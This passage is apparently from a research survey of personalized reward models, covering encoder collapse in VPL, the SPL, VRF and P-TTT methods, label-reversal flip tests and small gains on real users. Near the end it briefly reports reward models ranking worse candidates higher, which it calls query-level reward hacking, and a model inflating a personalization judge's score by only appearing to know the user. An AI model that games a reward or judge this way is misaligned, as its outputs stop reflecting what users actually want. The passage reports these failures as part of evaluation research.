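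Their test for collapse gives the encoder a user's comparisons, then gives it the same comparisons with every label reversed, as if from a person with exactly opposite tastes. On Pets, an encoder using Llama-3.2-3B passed. Reversing the labels changed μ to roughly −μ and left the variance alone. This makes sense, since the reversed labels point the opposite way but are equally strong evidence. With Llama-3.1-8B, neither the mean nor the variance changed, so the labels had no effect on the output. (VPL's reported accuracy on Pets with the 8B model is 75.3%, against 60.7% for a shared model. That is hard to reconcile with a complete collapse, so the plotted run may have used different settings.)

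Kim and Kim also count active dimensions, those in which μ varies between users by more than a small threshold. The next table gives their results with Llama-3.2-3B, including those for their own method, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL). A shared model scored 62.3% on UF-P-2 and 57.1% on UF-P-4.

| Data | β | VPL accuracy | VPL active | SPL accuracy | SPL active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 | 0.0000003 | 62.0% | 0% | 62.6% | 73% |
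| UF-P-2 | 0.000003 | 62.4% | 88% | 63.3% | 93% |
| UF-P-2 | 0.00003 | 62.3% | 14% | 62.7% | 70% |
| UF-P-4 | 0.0000003 | 56.9% | 0% | 61.5% | 77% |
| UF-P-4 | 0.000003 | 57.0% | 0% | 61.6% | 82% |
| UF-P-4 | 0.00003 | 57.0% | 0% | 61.6% | 77% |

On UF-P-4, VPL collapsed at every β and performed like the shared model. On UF-P-2, it collapsed at the smallest β but not at the two larger ones, and the 8B model showed the same pattern. These results fit Kim and Kim's explanation, that the reward model stops using z before z has become informative, better than they fit an overly strong penalty. If the penalty were the main cause, collapse should have been least likely at the smallest β.

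VPL gained almost no accuracy even when its user vector did not collapse. At the middle β on UF-P-2, 88% of the vector's dimensions were active, but VPL was only 0.1 points more accurate than the shared model. Active dimensions mean that the vector differs between users, but the differences could reflect the topics of their prompts rather than their tastes.

These results are very different from the 75% that Poddar and colleagues reported on UF-P-2, and the data probably explain much of the gap. Kim and Kim's version seems to include comparisons on which the user types agree. If the types disagreed on only a quarter of the comparisons, knowing the user's type perfectly could add at most 12.5 points of accuracy. Kobalczyk and colleagues' experiment suggests that including comparisons on which the types agree also makes it harder for an encoder to learn.

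Other groups have also found that VPL performs poorly. In Kalra and colleagues' six simulated control tasks, it scored below a shared reward model in five and 0.4 points above it in the sixth. In a task where users want a robot arm to reach different targets, VPL correctly predicted 52% of choices and Kalra and colleagues' own method predicted 93%, so the comparisons contained enough information to predict most choices. Their method finds the main directions in which preferred and rejected movements differ, then weights them for each user. Kalra and colleagues also report collapse in VPL, but their appendix describes runs that produced invalid numbers, which is a different fault.

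### Making the vector change sign

SPL turns the label-reversal test into part of the training. For each user, the encoder processes the real comparisons and a copy with all labels reversed. Let μ and ℓ be the mean and the log-variance for the real labels, and μ′ and ℓ′ those for the reversed ones. The extra loss is

½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η × ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and η is 0.1. The first part is 0 when the two means point in opposite directions and 1 when they point the same way. The second part is 0 when the log-variances point in the same direction. An encoder that outputs the same vector whatever the labels can't make this loss zero.

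SPL's second component changes the shape of the encoder's distribution. A Gaussian with separate variances is symmetrical around a single peak, so it may poorly describe users who fall into several groups. SPL draws z from a Gaussian and then passes it through two steps of a normalizing flow, a sequence of reversible transformations that can produce a more complicated distribution. Each step multiplies z by a scale and adds a shift.

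To control these steps, the encoder outputs a further vector, which is c for the real labels and c′ for the reversed ones. SPL splits it into two parts:

c_d = ½(c − c′) and c_s = ½(c + c′)

If c is (3, 1) and c′ is (−1, 1), then c_d is (2, 0) and c_s is (1, 1). Reversing the labels changes the sign of c_d but does not change c_s. The network computes the shift from c_d alone and the scale from c_s alone. Anything in c that reflects only the subject of the prompts cancels out of c_d, so the new information used to shift z comes from the labels.

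The third component, adaptive conditioning, changes how the reward model uses z. VPL joins z to the response's embedding and passes both through a network. SPL instead uses z to compute a multiplier and an offset for each number in the embedding, so z can strengthen or weaken particular features of a response.

SPL avoided collapse in every setting in the table. At the middle β, it beat the shared model by 4.5 points on UF-P-4 and one point on UF-P-2. The gains with the 8B model were similar (4.8 and 1.1 points). UF-P-4 leaves more room for improvement because four types of user disagree more often than two. Training took less than 2% longer than with VPL. As with VPL, these gains come from recognizing familiar types of user.

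The name of the method suggests that the sign-change loss does most of the work, but Kim and Kim's own tests of the components on UF-P-4 indicate otherwise. These are the results with the 8B model:

| Components | Accuracy | Active dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| None (VPL) | 57.1% | 0% |
| Sign-change loss | 57.2% | 0% |
| Adaptive conditioning | 57.0% | 0% |
| Sign-change loss and conditioning | 56.9% | 0% |
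| Flow | 59.1% | 11% |
| Flow and conditioning | 62.1% | 93% |
| Flow and sign-change loss | 62.1% | 94% |
| All three | 62.2% | 96% |

Without the flow, the encoder collapsed in every case. With the flow, adding either of the other components was enough to prevent collapse, and adding both helped little more. Splitting c into two parts also matters, since accuracy fell to 60.6% when Kim and Kim used an ordinary flow instead in the full system.

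The sign-change loss was more important for the 3B model. Removing it lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%, although 79% of the dimensions remained active. Conditioning helped when Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the labels at random. The full 3B system still reached 61.4% accuracy, compared with 58.1% for the version without conditioning.

In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) encountered collapse in a setting where each user's comparisons stay on that user's device. With so little data in one place, they argue, the divergence penalty outweighs the benefit of predicting the labels. They replace the fixed prior with a weighted mixture of other users' distributions, so that the penalty is smaller for a user who resembles somebody else. They also cap the variance and, for one base model,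 randomly hide its own prediction half the time during training. Hiding the prediction forces the system to rely on z, which directly addresses Kim and Kim's second cause.

Their results are harder to apply to reward models in general. In their formula, the user vector adds a fixed amount to the odds of the first or second response, regardless of what the responses contain. A user vector could therefore make the model favor the response listed first, but it couldn't represent a user's preference for helpful answers.

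### Carrying uncertainty into the reward

VPL and SPL represent uncertainty about the user as a spread of possible vectors, but the reward model scores a response with one vector at a time. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) introduces *Variational Reward Factorization* (VRF), which lets uncertainty affect the predicted probability of each choice. Like Cai and colleagues' model, VRF scores responses with a weighted sum of shared reward functions. An encoder supplies the weights in one pass, so a new user needs no gradient steps.

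The encoder first turns each comparison into its own Gaussian, with mean μᵢ and variance sᵢ². It then multiplies these together, which gives a combined Gaussian with

1/s² = Σᵢ 1/sᵢ² and μ = s² × Σᵢ μᵢ/sᵢ²

If one comparison gives a mean of 1 with variance 0.25 and another gives a mean of 0 with variance 1, the combined estimate has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.2. The first comparison counts four times as much because its variance is a quarter as large. Any number of comparisons can be combined, in any order, and each new one reduces the variance.

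However, the combined variance doesn't depend on whether the comparisons agree. Means of 1 and −1 produce the same variance as two means of 1. In Lee and colleagues' example of two PRISM users with ten comparisons each, the user with more varied preferences has the larger variance. That difference must therefore come from the encoder's uncertainty about individual comparisons.

Each shared reward function also has its own Gaussian in the same space. A function receives more weight the closer its Gaussian is to the user's in both mean and standard deviation. The weights are positive and sum to 1. If a user's comparisons suggest different preferences, the user's Gaussian will often lie between those of several functions, and the user will receive a mixture of those functions.

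The final step asks how far those functions disagree about a pair of responses. Let m be the weighted average of their score differences and v the weighted variance. VRF predicts the user's choice with probability

σ( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

Suppose one function puts response A ahead by 4 points and another puts it behind by 2. With equal weights, the mean m is 1 and the variance v is 9. An ordinary model would convert a lead of 1 into a 0.73 probability that the user prefers A, but VRF gives 0.62. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, m is 3.4 and v is 3.24, and VRF gives 0.91 instead of 0.97. During training, this adjustment for variance reduces the influence of comparisons on which the functions in the user's mixture disagree.

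The correction only divides m by a positive number, so it never changes which response the model ranks higher. VRF scores a single response with the plain weighted sum. The uncertainty therefore improves accuracy only through training, and the scores used to optimize a language model don't show when a user's tastes are unclear.

Lee and colleagues compared the methods with Qwen3-0.6B as the base model. The table shows accuracy for new users, averaged over five runs.

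| Data | Shared model | VPL | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 90.5% | 86.9% | 95.1% |
| Reddit TL;DR, 150 comparisons per training user | 60.4% | 56.7% | 62.4% |
| PRISM | 60.2% | 58.8% | 61.6% |

VPL did worse than the shared model on all three datasets. Collapse alone would not cause this, since VPL with a collapsed encoder should be about as accurate as the shared model. The encoder may have added noise, or the rest of VPL's design may suit these datasets less well.

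VRF's gains on the two datasets from real people are 2.0 and 1.4 points, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.1 points between runs. The gains depend on several parts of the design. Replacing the uncertainty-corrected loss with the ordinary log loss lowered accuracy on PRISM to 58.1%, below the shared model's accuracy. Replacing the mixture prior, which is built from the shared functions' Gaussians, with a standard Gaussian lowered it to 60.3%. Averaging the comparisons instead of weighting them by certainty lowered accuracy by one point on PRISM and by only 0.1 on PersonalLLM.

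VRF's predicted probabilities were also better calibrated than the shared model's in most tests. Calibration error measures the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. On PRISM, with training and new users combined, it fell from 0.084 for the shared model to 0.027 for VRF. On TL;DR, it fell from 0.135 to 0.076 with 100 comparisons per training user, but rose slightly, from 0.116 to 0.122, with 150.

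Once the language model has processed the comparisons, VRF computes a new user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds. The three methods in the study that fit each user by gradient descent take 83 to 114 milliseconds. For a million users, VRF would need ten minutes of computing, and the other methods about 23 to 32 hours.

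## Label-reversal tests and weight updates in the forward pass

Reversing the labels in a user's history showed that some encoders ignored them. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues applied the same test to reward models that take the comparisons in their input and found that small models of this kind made little use of the labels. They then proposed Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT), which writes a user's comparisons into the model's weights during the forward pass. Preferred and rejected responses enter the update with opposite signs, so reversing the labels reverses the update.

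### Counting the predictions that change

In each test case, the model receives four comparisons from a simulated user and predicts that user's choice between two new responses. Wang and colleagues swapped the labels on some or all of the four comparisons and left the text unchanged. They kept an altered set only if at least one simulated user could have given those labels and every such user would choose the new response that the original user rejected. On UF-P-2, where users prefer either the more helpful response or the more honest one, this means reversing exactly the labels on which the two types of user disagree.

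The flip rate is the share of initially correct predictions that change when the labels are reversed. Models conditioned in context had an average flip rate of only 14.05%. The smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had flip rates of 6.8% on UF-P-2 and 20.8% on UF-P-4.

The 7% flip rate means that the labels hardly affected the in-context models' predictions. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this, because the models scored barely above 50% on UF-P-2, and a model would score about 50% whether it ignored the user or responded to the labels haphazardly. If it responded haphazardly, about half of its correct predictions would change after a reversal.

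### What the models may use instead

The history did help the models fit the training data, perhaps because its text let them identify individual cases. Each contested comparison in UF-P-2 seems to appear twice, once with each type's label. The two copies come with different histories, each containing four comparisons from a pool of 100. There are nearly four million such sets, so the text of the history almost always identifies the copy. A model can then memorize the answer without using the labels in the history, but this doesn't help with new prompts.

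Research on meta-learning distinguishes this from ignoring the support set. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019) explains that a model can ignore the support set if a single set of predictions fits every training task. That is impossible on contested comparisons, because the two types of user give opposite answers. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (2020) describes another failure, in which the model uses the support set in a way that works only on the training tasks. To fix this, it varies the labels while keeping the inputs the same. For UF-P-2, developers could pair each target with the same four comparisons twice, once with each type's labels.

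Wang and colleagues added an instruction to infer the user's tastes from the labels, in both training and testing, but this did not reliably make the model use them. The smaller model's flip rate rose from 6.8% to 9.0% on UF-P-2 but fell from 20.8% to 8.2% on UF-P-4, where accuracy also fell by 1.7 points.

Language models can also make little use of labels in ordinary classification. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu et al., 2022) found that replacing the labels of the examples in a prompt with random ones lowered performance by at most about five points, and by less than one point for MetaICL, a model trained across many tasks to learn from examples in its input. But these models could do without the labels because they had already learned in pretraining to recognize, for example, a positive film review, whereas a model can't learn a new user's tastes from pretraining.

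### Whether larger models use the labels

Size affects how models respond to reversed labels, and the two models in Wang and colleagues' experiments have only 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2023), small models mostly kept their original answers when every example had the wrong label. One large model's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which shows that it was following the reversed labels. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written instructions, made models less likely to follow reversed labels, and both of Wang and colleagues' models are instruction-tuned.

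Size is not the only factor, however. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model eight examples for each of eight classification tasks. Its average accuracy was 79.3% with correct labels and 52.8% with reversed ones, so the reversed labels disrupted its answers, but it did not consistently adopt the new meanings. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that models with just over a billion parameters could learn reversed labels on some tasks.

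*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) fine-tuned models on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels, so that they had to learn what each label meant from the examples. This training also restored some of their ability to follow reversed labels, although it included no reversed labels. These classification tests are harder in one respect than predicting preferences, because they require a model to call a positive review negative, whereas a preference for honesty over helpfulness doesn't contradict the meaning of any word.

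The closest study of personal preferences is *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation*, by Xisen Jin and colleagues. They built a synthetic test in which any candidate response can be the best one, depending on the feedback in the user's history. Without fine-tuning, models struggled to predict preferences and write suitable responses. Fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did better, and Jin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning is almost necessary for models to use the feedback. A flip rate of 14% may therefore reflect small models and limited training data more than in-context conditioning itself.

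*APM* (2026) uses a similar design to test written responses. A user is equally likely to want each style principle followed or opposed, so a model that ignores the user has an expected score at the midpoint of the scale. Without this balance, a judge can mistake the appearance of personalization for actual personalization. Telling one model to write as if it knew the user well, with no information about them, raised its score from an ordinary judge by 369%.

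### Writing comparisons into the weights

P-TTT builds on *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a method for processing long texts. Each layer of a transformer contains a block that expands its input into a long vector of activations, k, and uses a matrix W to convert k into the block's output. The method updates W as the model processes a text. Each update associates k at one token with a vector representing the next token. When similar activations occur later, the updated W makes that next token more likely. This helps the model recall a long document, but it doesn't record which of two responses a user preferred.

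Wang and colleagues instead update the weights once for each comparison:

1. The model processes the prompt with each of the two responses. It takes the activations at the final token of the preferred response, k⁺, and of the rejected response, k⁻.
2. It computes a vector v from the weights of the reward head, the final layer that produces the score. This vector gives the direction in which to change the block's output.
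3. It adds η·v·(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ to W, where η is a step size of 0.5.
4. After repeating this for every comparison, it scores new responses with the altered matrix. The comparisons no longer need to be in the input.

The model adapts one such matrix in every sixth layer. After m comparisons, each adapted matrix is

Wᵤ = W₀ + η v Σᵢ (kᵢ⁺ − kᵢ⁻)ᵀ

During training, the model makes these updates from a user's history, and the outer loop trains all the model's parameters to minimize the log loss on a held-out comparison from the same user. The network therefore learns activations that make the updates useful.

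### A vote weighted by similarity

Suppose the block's output goes straight to a reward head with weights v_r. For a new response with activations k, the update changes the reward by

η (v_r · v) Σᵢ (kᵢ⁺ · k − kᵢ⁻ · k)

If v points in the same direction as v_r, each response the user preferred adds to the new response's score in proportion to how similar the two responses are, and each response the user rejected subtracts from it in the same way. For example, let v and v_r be the same unit vector, and suppose the user has made one comparison, with k⁺ = (1, 0) and k⁻ = (0, 1). A new response at (0.8, 0.2) gains 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3, and one at (0.2, 0.8) loses 0.3. If the two new responses began with equal scores, the model now gives the first a 65% chance of being preferred. Four such comparisons would raise that to 92%. Reversing the label swaps the gain and the loss.

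The system can store a user's whole history as one vector per adapted matrix, the sum of the differences k⁺ − k⁻. For the smaller model, this comes to about 20,000 numbers. P-TTT thus resembles an encoder that adds up one vector per comparison. Its formula makes the sum change sign when the labels are reversed, while Kim and Kim's encoder had to learn a similar property through an extra loss.

Wang and colleagues prove that, in a model with a single transformer block, reversing every label in the history exactly negates the change in the gap between two new responses' scores. With several adapted layers, an update in one layer changes the activations that later layers receive, so the change may not be exactly negated. A second theorem states that a new response gains reward if it matches a preferred one and loses reward if it matches a rejected one. This theorem also assumes that the contributions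 of all other stored responses cancel out.

Even an exact reversal doesn't always change the prediction. Suppose the user's comparisons move the gap between responses A and B by 0.6 in favor of A. If the original weights favor A by 0.2, the gap is 0.8 with the real labels and −0.4 with the reversed ones, so the prediction changes. If they favor A by 1, the gap is 1.6 with the real labels and 0.4 with the reversed ones, so the prediction doesn't change.

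### Flip rate, ablations and speed

P-TTT had an average flip rate of 77.81%. The comparison with 14.05% is not entirely fair, because the test counts only the cases that each model initially gets right. An in-context model with 53% accuracy on UF-P-2 gets most of those cases right by chance, whereas P-TTT more often gets them right because of the history. But the gap is far too large for this difference to explain all of it.

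Wang and colleagues also tested two versions of the smaller model, each without one of the method's two main parts. One updated and applied the weights at every token instead of once per response. The other replaced the preference update with Feng and colleagues' next-token update.

| Version | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |
| Updates at every token | 59.5% | 50.2% | 53.7% |
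| Next-token update | 50.1% | 58.2% | 49.9% |
| Shared model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |

The next-token update was about as accurate as a shared model, so storing the text of the history without the labels barely helped. Updating at every token did worse than the shared model on UF-P-4. A preference applies to a whole response, and many of the words in a preferred response have nothing to do with why the user chose it.

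Keeping the comparisons in the input as well as in the weights changed accuracy by less than half a point on each dataset. The weights therefore seem to hold almost all the information about the user that this model can extract from four comparisons.

P-TTT took 2.4 to 4.7 seconds to score a batch of 32 samples. It was 1.70 to 1.83 times as fast as in-context conditioning and 6.2 to 9.7 times as fast as fine-tuning the model for each user. The fine-tuning baseline took three optimization steps and restarted from the original model for every sample, even when two samples came from the same user. A service could adapt once per user and reuse the result, so the fine-tuning comparison overstates P-TTT's speed advantage for users who return often.

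### Relation to MAML

P-TTT's update is one step of gradient descent on the loss −vᵀW(k⁺ − k⁻). The gradient with respect to W is −v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ, which the model can compute from quantities it already has, without a backward pass. As in MAML, the outer loop trains the model to perform well after this inner step. The inner loss is linear in W, so in a single block its second derivatives with respect to W are zero, and MAML's outer gradient for the starting matrix needs no Hessian correction. The outer loop must still differentiate through the update to train the parameters that produce k⁺, k⁻ and v.

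A drawback of the linear loss is that it doesn't shrink the update when the model already predicted the user's choice. The log loss would scale the gradient by only 0.05 for a choice predicted with 95% confidence. With P-TTT's linear loss, a choice that nearly everyone would make can move the weights as far as one that reveals something about the user. The outer loop can compensate only by learning activations that differ little between the two responses in such cases.

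There is some dispute about whether this kind of update counts as meta-learning. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) shows that a broad class of such updates is equivalent to linear attention, a simplified form of the attention that transformers use. Liu, Elflein and colleagues also retrained models with the sign of the inner step reversed, so that each step increased the inner loss. The models performed about as well as before because their other parameters adapted. The same could happen in P-TTT if training reversed the sign of v. P-TTT is sensitive to labels because preferred and rejected responses have opposite signs, whichever sign each has. It still fits Hospedales and colleagues' wider definition of meta-learning.

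### When a prediction should not change

A high flip rate is desirable in Wang and colleagues' test because they included only cases in which the right answer changes. Other preferences should stay the same when the labels are reversed. If a user has repeatedly chosen blunt answers over polite ones, reversing those labels should change which of two equally accurate answers the model favors, but it shouldn't make the model favor a wrong medicine dose over the right one. A model that reversed every ranking would score 100% on the flip test but would also start favoring the wrong dose. A fuller test would also count how often reversing the labels changes the model's ranking on comparisons where all users agree.

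P-TTT can preserve a shared preference if the original weights favor the better response by a large enough margin. UF-P-2 provides little training for this, because when a contested comparison appears with both labels, the best shared prediction is a tie. UF-P-4 seems to contain more shared preferences, since a shared model scores 58% on it.

*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) presents HyRe, another method that adapts in a single forward pass. HyRe trains one network with several reward heads, then uses one to five labeled examples to give more weight to the heads that best match the user. If every head scores one response higher than another, no reweighting can reverse that order. This protects preferences that all the heads share, but it also prevents HyRe from fitting a user whose taste none of the heads represents.

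Models can also respond too strongly to a user's history. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a user who likes a lively home full of people and asks for help with a moody cat. With that preference in its memory, the model became much more likely to use words such as "reunion" and "lively". *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), which compares eight personalization methods, found that personalization can make models less safe. Mistaken labels are also a concern in P-TTT. If four comparisons are equally similar to a new case, one wrong label halves their combined effect, because it cancels one of the three correct ones.

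The flip test is hard to run on real people because nobody knows what a PRISM volunteer with reversed labels would choose. For a simulated user, a known rule determines this. Researchers could instead find two people who chose differently on the same comparison, give the model each person's real history in turn, and check whether its prediction changes to match each person's choice.

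## What adaptation gains over one shared reward model

In the best-documented tests on real people, adapted reward models predict choices at most two percentage points better than a shared model, compared with up to 25 points better on simulated users. Most of this gap comes from how researchers build the simulated users, and neither figure measures whether people would get better responses.

### Results on real people

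Cai and colleagues ran the widest comparison of methods on real people. The table gives user-level accuracy, averaged over 20 random splits. PAL and LoRe give each user a set of weights over shared components but don't meta-learn a starting point for those weights. The TL;DR columns differ in how many comparisons each training user provided.

| Method | PRISM, all users | PRISM, new users | TL;DR (100), new users | TL;DR (150), new users |
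|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward V1, unchanged | 59.5% | 59.5% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Skywork-Reward V2, unchanged | 60.3% | 60.1% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Shared model | 64.4% | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| GPO | 64.2% | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| VPL | 64.3% | 64.0% | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| PAL | 61.5% | 61.4% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.4% | 64.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
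| Meta Reward Modeling, V1 | 64.9% | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, V2 | 65.3% | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

Most of the improvement on PRISM comes from training a shared model on its users' comparisons, which raises accuracy by about five points over the unchanged Skywork model. Adapting to each person then adds less than one point.

The paper's headline improvement on PRISM is 1.4%, the relative difference between 65.3% and 64.4%. But the 65.3% comes from Skywork V2 embeddings, while most of the baselines, apparently including the shared model, use the older V1. Meta Reward Modeling scores 64.9% on V1, so the gain with the same embeddings is 0.5 points, and the newer embeddings account for the other 0.4. Cai and colleagues mark only the V2 results as statistically significant improvements over the best baseline, and they don't report a shared model trained on V2 embeddings.

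The shared model's overall score of 64.4% also looks slightly too high. It scored 64.3% on training users and 64.2% on new ones, so the overall figure should lie between those numbers. For new users alone, adaptation improves on the shared model by 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 to 1.3 points on TL;DR.

Meta Reward Modeling scored 64.8% on PRISM users who took part in training and 64.9% on those who didn't. Its gain over one shared reward model was just as small for the training users, so the small gain can't be explained by users being new.

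Ryan and colleagues found a larger lead for the shared model, which beat VPL and PAL by 3 to 10 points on PRISM and by 8 to 13 points on Chatbot Arena, but it had also trained on much more data. When Cai and colleagues trained the methods on the same users, VPL matched the shared model on PRISM, so much of the gap in Ryan and colleagues' results may come from the difference in training data. Developers still face a practical risk, because a method that can use only part of the data may lose more than it gains from personalization.

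*Personalized RewardBench* seems to show larger gains. In two of its three subject areas, Ma and colleagues found that GPO and VPL scored six to ten points higher than a shared model fine-tuned from the same Llama model. In the third, both scored slightly lower. However, the existing 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model, which had no information about the user, outscored both methods in all three areas. The gains could therefore come from better general judgment rather than adaptation to individual users, especially as the benchmark has only one question per user.

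### Results on simulated users

Wang and colleagues gave every method four comparisons per user. These are the results with the 0.5-billion-parameter base model:

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| VPL | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
| GPO | 50.5% | 55.4% | 50.3% |
| PLUS | 51.8% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| SPL | 52.7% | 58.8% | 50.2% |
| In-context conditioning | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
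| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

P-TTT, the forward-pass method, also did best with the 1-billion-parameter model, at 74.5%, 64.6% and 62.5%. Meta Reward Modeling gained 20 points over the shared model on UF-P-2 but only one point on UF-P-4. Its two adaptable weights may suit a population with two types of user better than one with four. Its gain on UF-P-4 was nearly four points with the larger base model, so the quality of the base model matters too.

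The low scores for encoders are harder to interpret. VPL scored 50% here but 75% on contested UF-P-2 comparisons in Poddar and colleagues' original experiment, which used the even older GPT-2. Wang and colleagues used the original authors' code and tuned each method, but they drew all support comparisons from one pool of 100. Poddar and colleagues had found it essential to repeat each training comparison with several support sets. Until someone varies these conditions one at a time, the table is better evidence that P-TTT can identify the user than that VPL cannot.

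Two methods summarize the user in text instead of computing a vector or changing weights. SynthesizeMe uses a language model to infer a persona from the user's choices. Adding these personas to Ryan and colleagues' shared reward model changed its accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.7 points, well within the margins of error. PLUS, which trains its summarizer, beat the shared model by only 0.2 to 1.9 points in Wang and colleagues' tests.

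### Why people and simulations give different answers

The next table compares each dataset's shared model with the best adapted model on the same embeddings or base model. It includes Lee, Kweon and colleagues' result for VRF on their version of PersonalLLM. The last column gives the share of the shared model's errors that adaptation removed.

| Data | Shared | Adapted | Gain in points | Errors removed |
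|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 | 49.9% | 75.4% | 25.5 | 51% |
| PersonalLLM, Wang and colleagues | 48.8% | 61.3% | 12.4 | 24% |
| PersonalLLM, Lee, Kweon and colleagues | 90.5% | 95.1% | 4.6 | 48% |
| UF-P-4 | 58.4% | 64.0% | 5.7 | 14% |
| TL;DR (150), new users | 68.2% | 69.5% | 1.3 | 4% |
| PRISM, new users | 64.2% | 64.9% | 0.7 | 2% |

The best-supported explanation is that in some simulations, users disagree on nearly every comparison. On Wang and colleagues' version of UF-P-2, a shared model does no better than chance, so any information about the user can produce a large gain. The two PersonalLLM results show how much the choice of comparisons matters. Both studies simulate users as mixtures of ten reward models, yet a shared model scores 49% in one and 90% in the other. Wang and colleagues don't describe filtering for disagreement, but a score at chance suggests that their comparisons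 split the users about evenly.

Real people agree enough that one shared reward model can predict many of their choices. Skywork's model predicts 60% of PRISM choices without any training on PRISM, and a shared model trained on half the participants does equally well on the other half. Even when Ryan and colleagues kept only comparisons on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed, their shared model scored 62% to 64%.

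But agreement can't be the whole explanation. If people agreed about nearly everything and chose consistently, a good shared model would be right nearly all the time, as in the 90% version of PersonalLLM. On PRISM, the shared model is wrong about 36% of choices, and adaptation corrects almost none of those errors. The remaining errors must come from inconsistent choices, common preferences that the model hasn't learned, or personal preferences that a few comparisons don't reveal.

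Inconsistent choices reduce the measured gain by a predictable amount. Suppose a share f of the test labels are random reversals of what the person usually prefers. A model that predicts the usual preference with accuracy a then has a measured accuracy of

(1 − f)a + f(1 − a) = f + (1 − 2f)a

If a fraction f of the test labels is reversed, the difference between two models is multiplied by 1 − 2f. With a quarter of the labels reversed, UF-P-2's gain of 25.5 points would still be about 13. Reducing it to 0.7 would require reversing almost 49% of the labels, and then even a perfect model would score only 51%. Since a shared model scores 64% on PRISM, noise in the test labels alone can't explain the gap. Noise in the support set also makes adaptation harder, but VPL still beat the shared model in Poddar and colleagues' simulation when a quarter of those labels were reversed.

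How much a given number of comparisons helps depends on how complicated people's tastes are. Wang and colleagues' simulated users supplied four comparisons, fewer than most PRISM users, yet the gains were much larger. Four can be enough to identify which of two known types a user is, but a real person might want blunt answers about politics, gentle ones about health and short ones about everything else. The results on TL;DR fit this explanation. New users there supplied 50 comparisons, the gains were nearly twice those on PRISM, and GPO and LoRe beat the shared model, which they didn't do on PRISM. However, TL;DR users also only chose between summaries, so their earlier choices were probably more relevant to the later ones.

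Very different combinations of these causes would produce the same small gain. Suppose adaptation helps only on contested comparisons, where a shared model scores 50%. If 10% of PRISM comparisons were contested and the adapted model predicted 57% of those correctly, the gain would be 0.7 points, about the same as if 3% were contested and it predicted 75% of them correctly. A better method could gain several more points in the first case but less than one in the second.

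### Choosing among candidate responses

A reward model can improve responses without any change to the language model. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N candidates and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Cai and colleagues tested only how well their model predicts choices, which they note may not reflect the quality of the resulting responses.

*Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, May 2026) tested selection among candidate texts on five writing tasks, including news headlines and product reviews. Each task used the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories. A language model that could look up examples of a user's writing produced up to 30 candidates per request. Quality was measured by ROUGE, which scores how much wording a candidate shares with the text the user wrote. One reward model was trained on all users' data, and each of the others on a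 single user's data. All were trained on ROUGE scores rather than comparisons.

Neither the global model nor the user-specific models were reliable. The global model chose no better than chance on titles for academic papers. The user-specific models did worse than the global one on product reviews, although their scores had a slightly higher average correlation with quality (0.43 against 0.40).

To explain this, Zhang and He derive an approximate formula for the quality of the selected response:

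quality ≈ μ + ρ × σ × c√(ln N)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of quality among the candidates, c is a constant, and ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and quality. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 30 candidates is about two standard deviations above average. Choosing with a reward model whose correlation is 0.4 would gain about 0.8 standard deviations, while a correlation of −0.2 would lose about 0.4. Generating more candidates increases both the gain and the loss.

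An average correlation can hide two kinds of failure. For some users, the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything, which Zhang and He call user-level collapse. For some requests, it ranks worse candidates higher, which they call query-level reward hacking. If α is the share of collapsed users and β the share of requests with a negative correlation among the remaining users, the effective correlation is

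(1 − α) × [(1 − β)ρ₊ − β|ρ₋|]

where ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the average positive and negative correlations. For product reviews, the user-specific models had α = 0.25, β = 0.19, ρ₊ = 0.32 and ρ₋ = −0.25, which gives 0.16. The global model had no collapsed users and negative correlations on only 4% of requests, so its effective correlation was 0.46.

The failure also depends on how the language model is prompted to write the candidates. When Zhang and He gave it a written description of the user's style, with or without examples, the user-specific models beat the global one on all five tasks. With both the description and the examples, the global model did worse than random choice on headlines, scoring 0.316 against 0.376.

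### A fix that learns which data to trust

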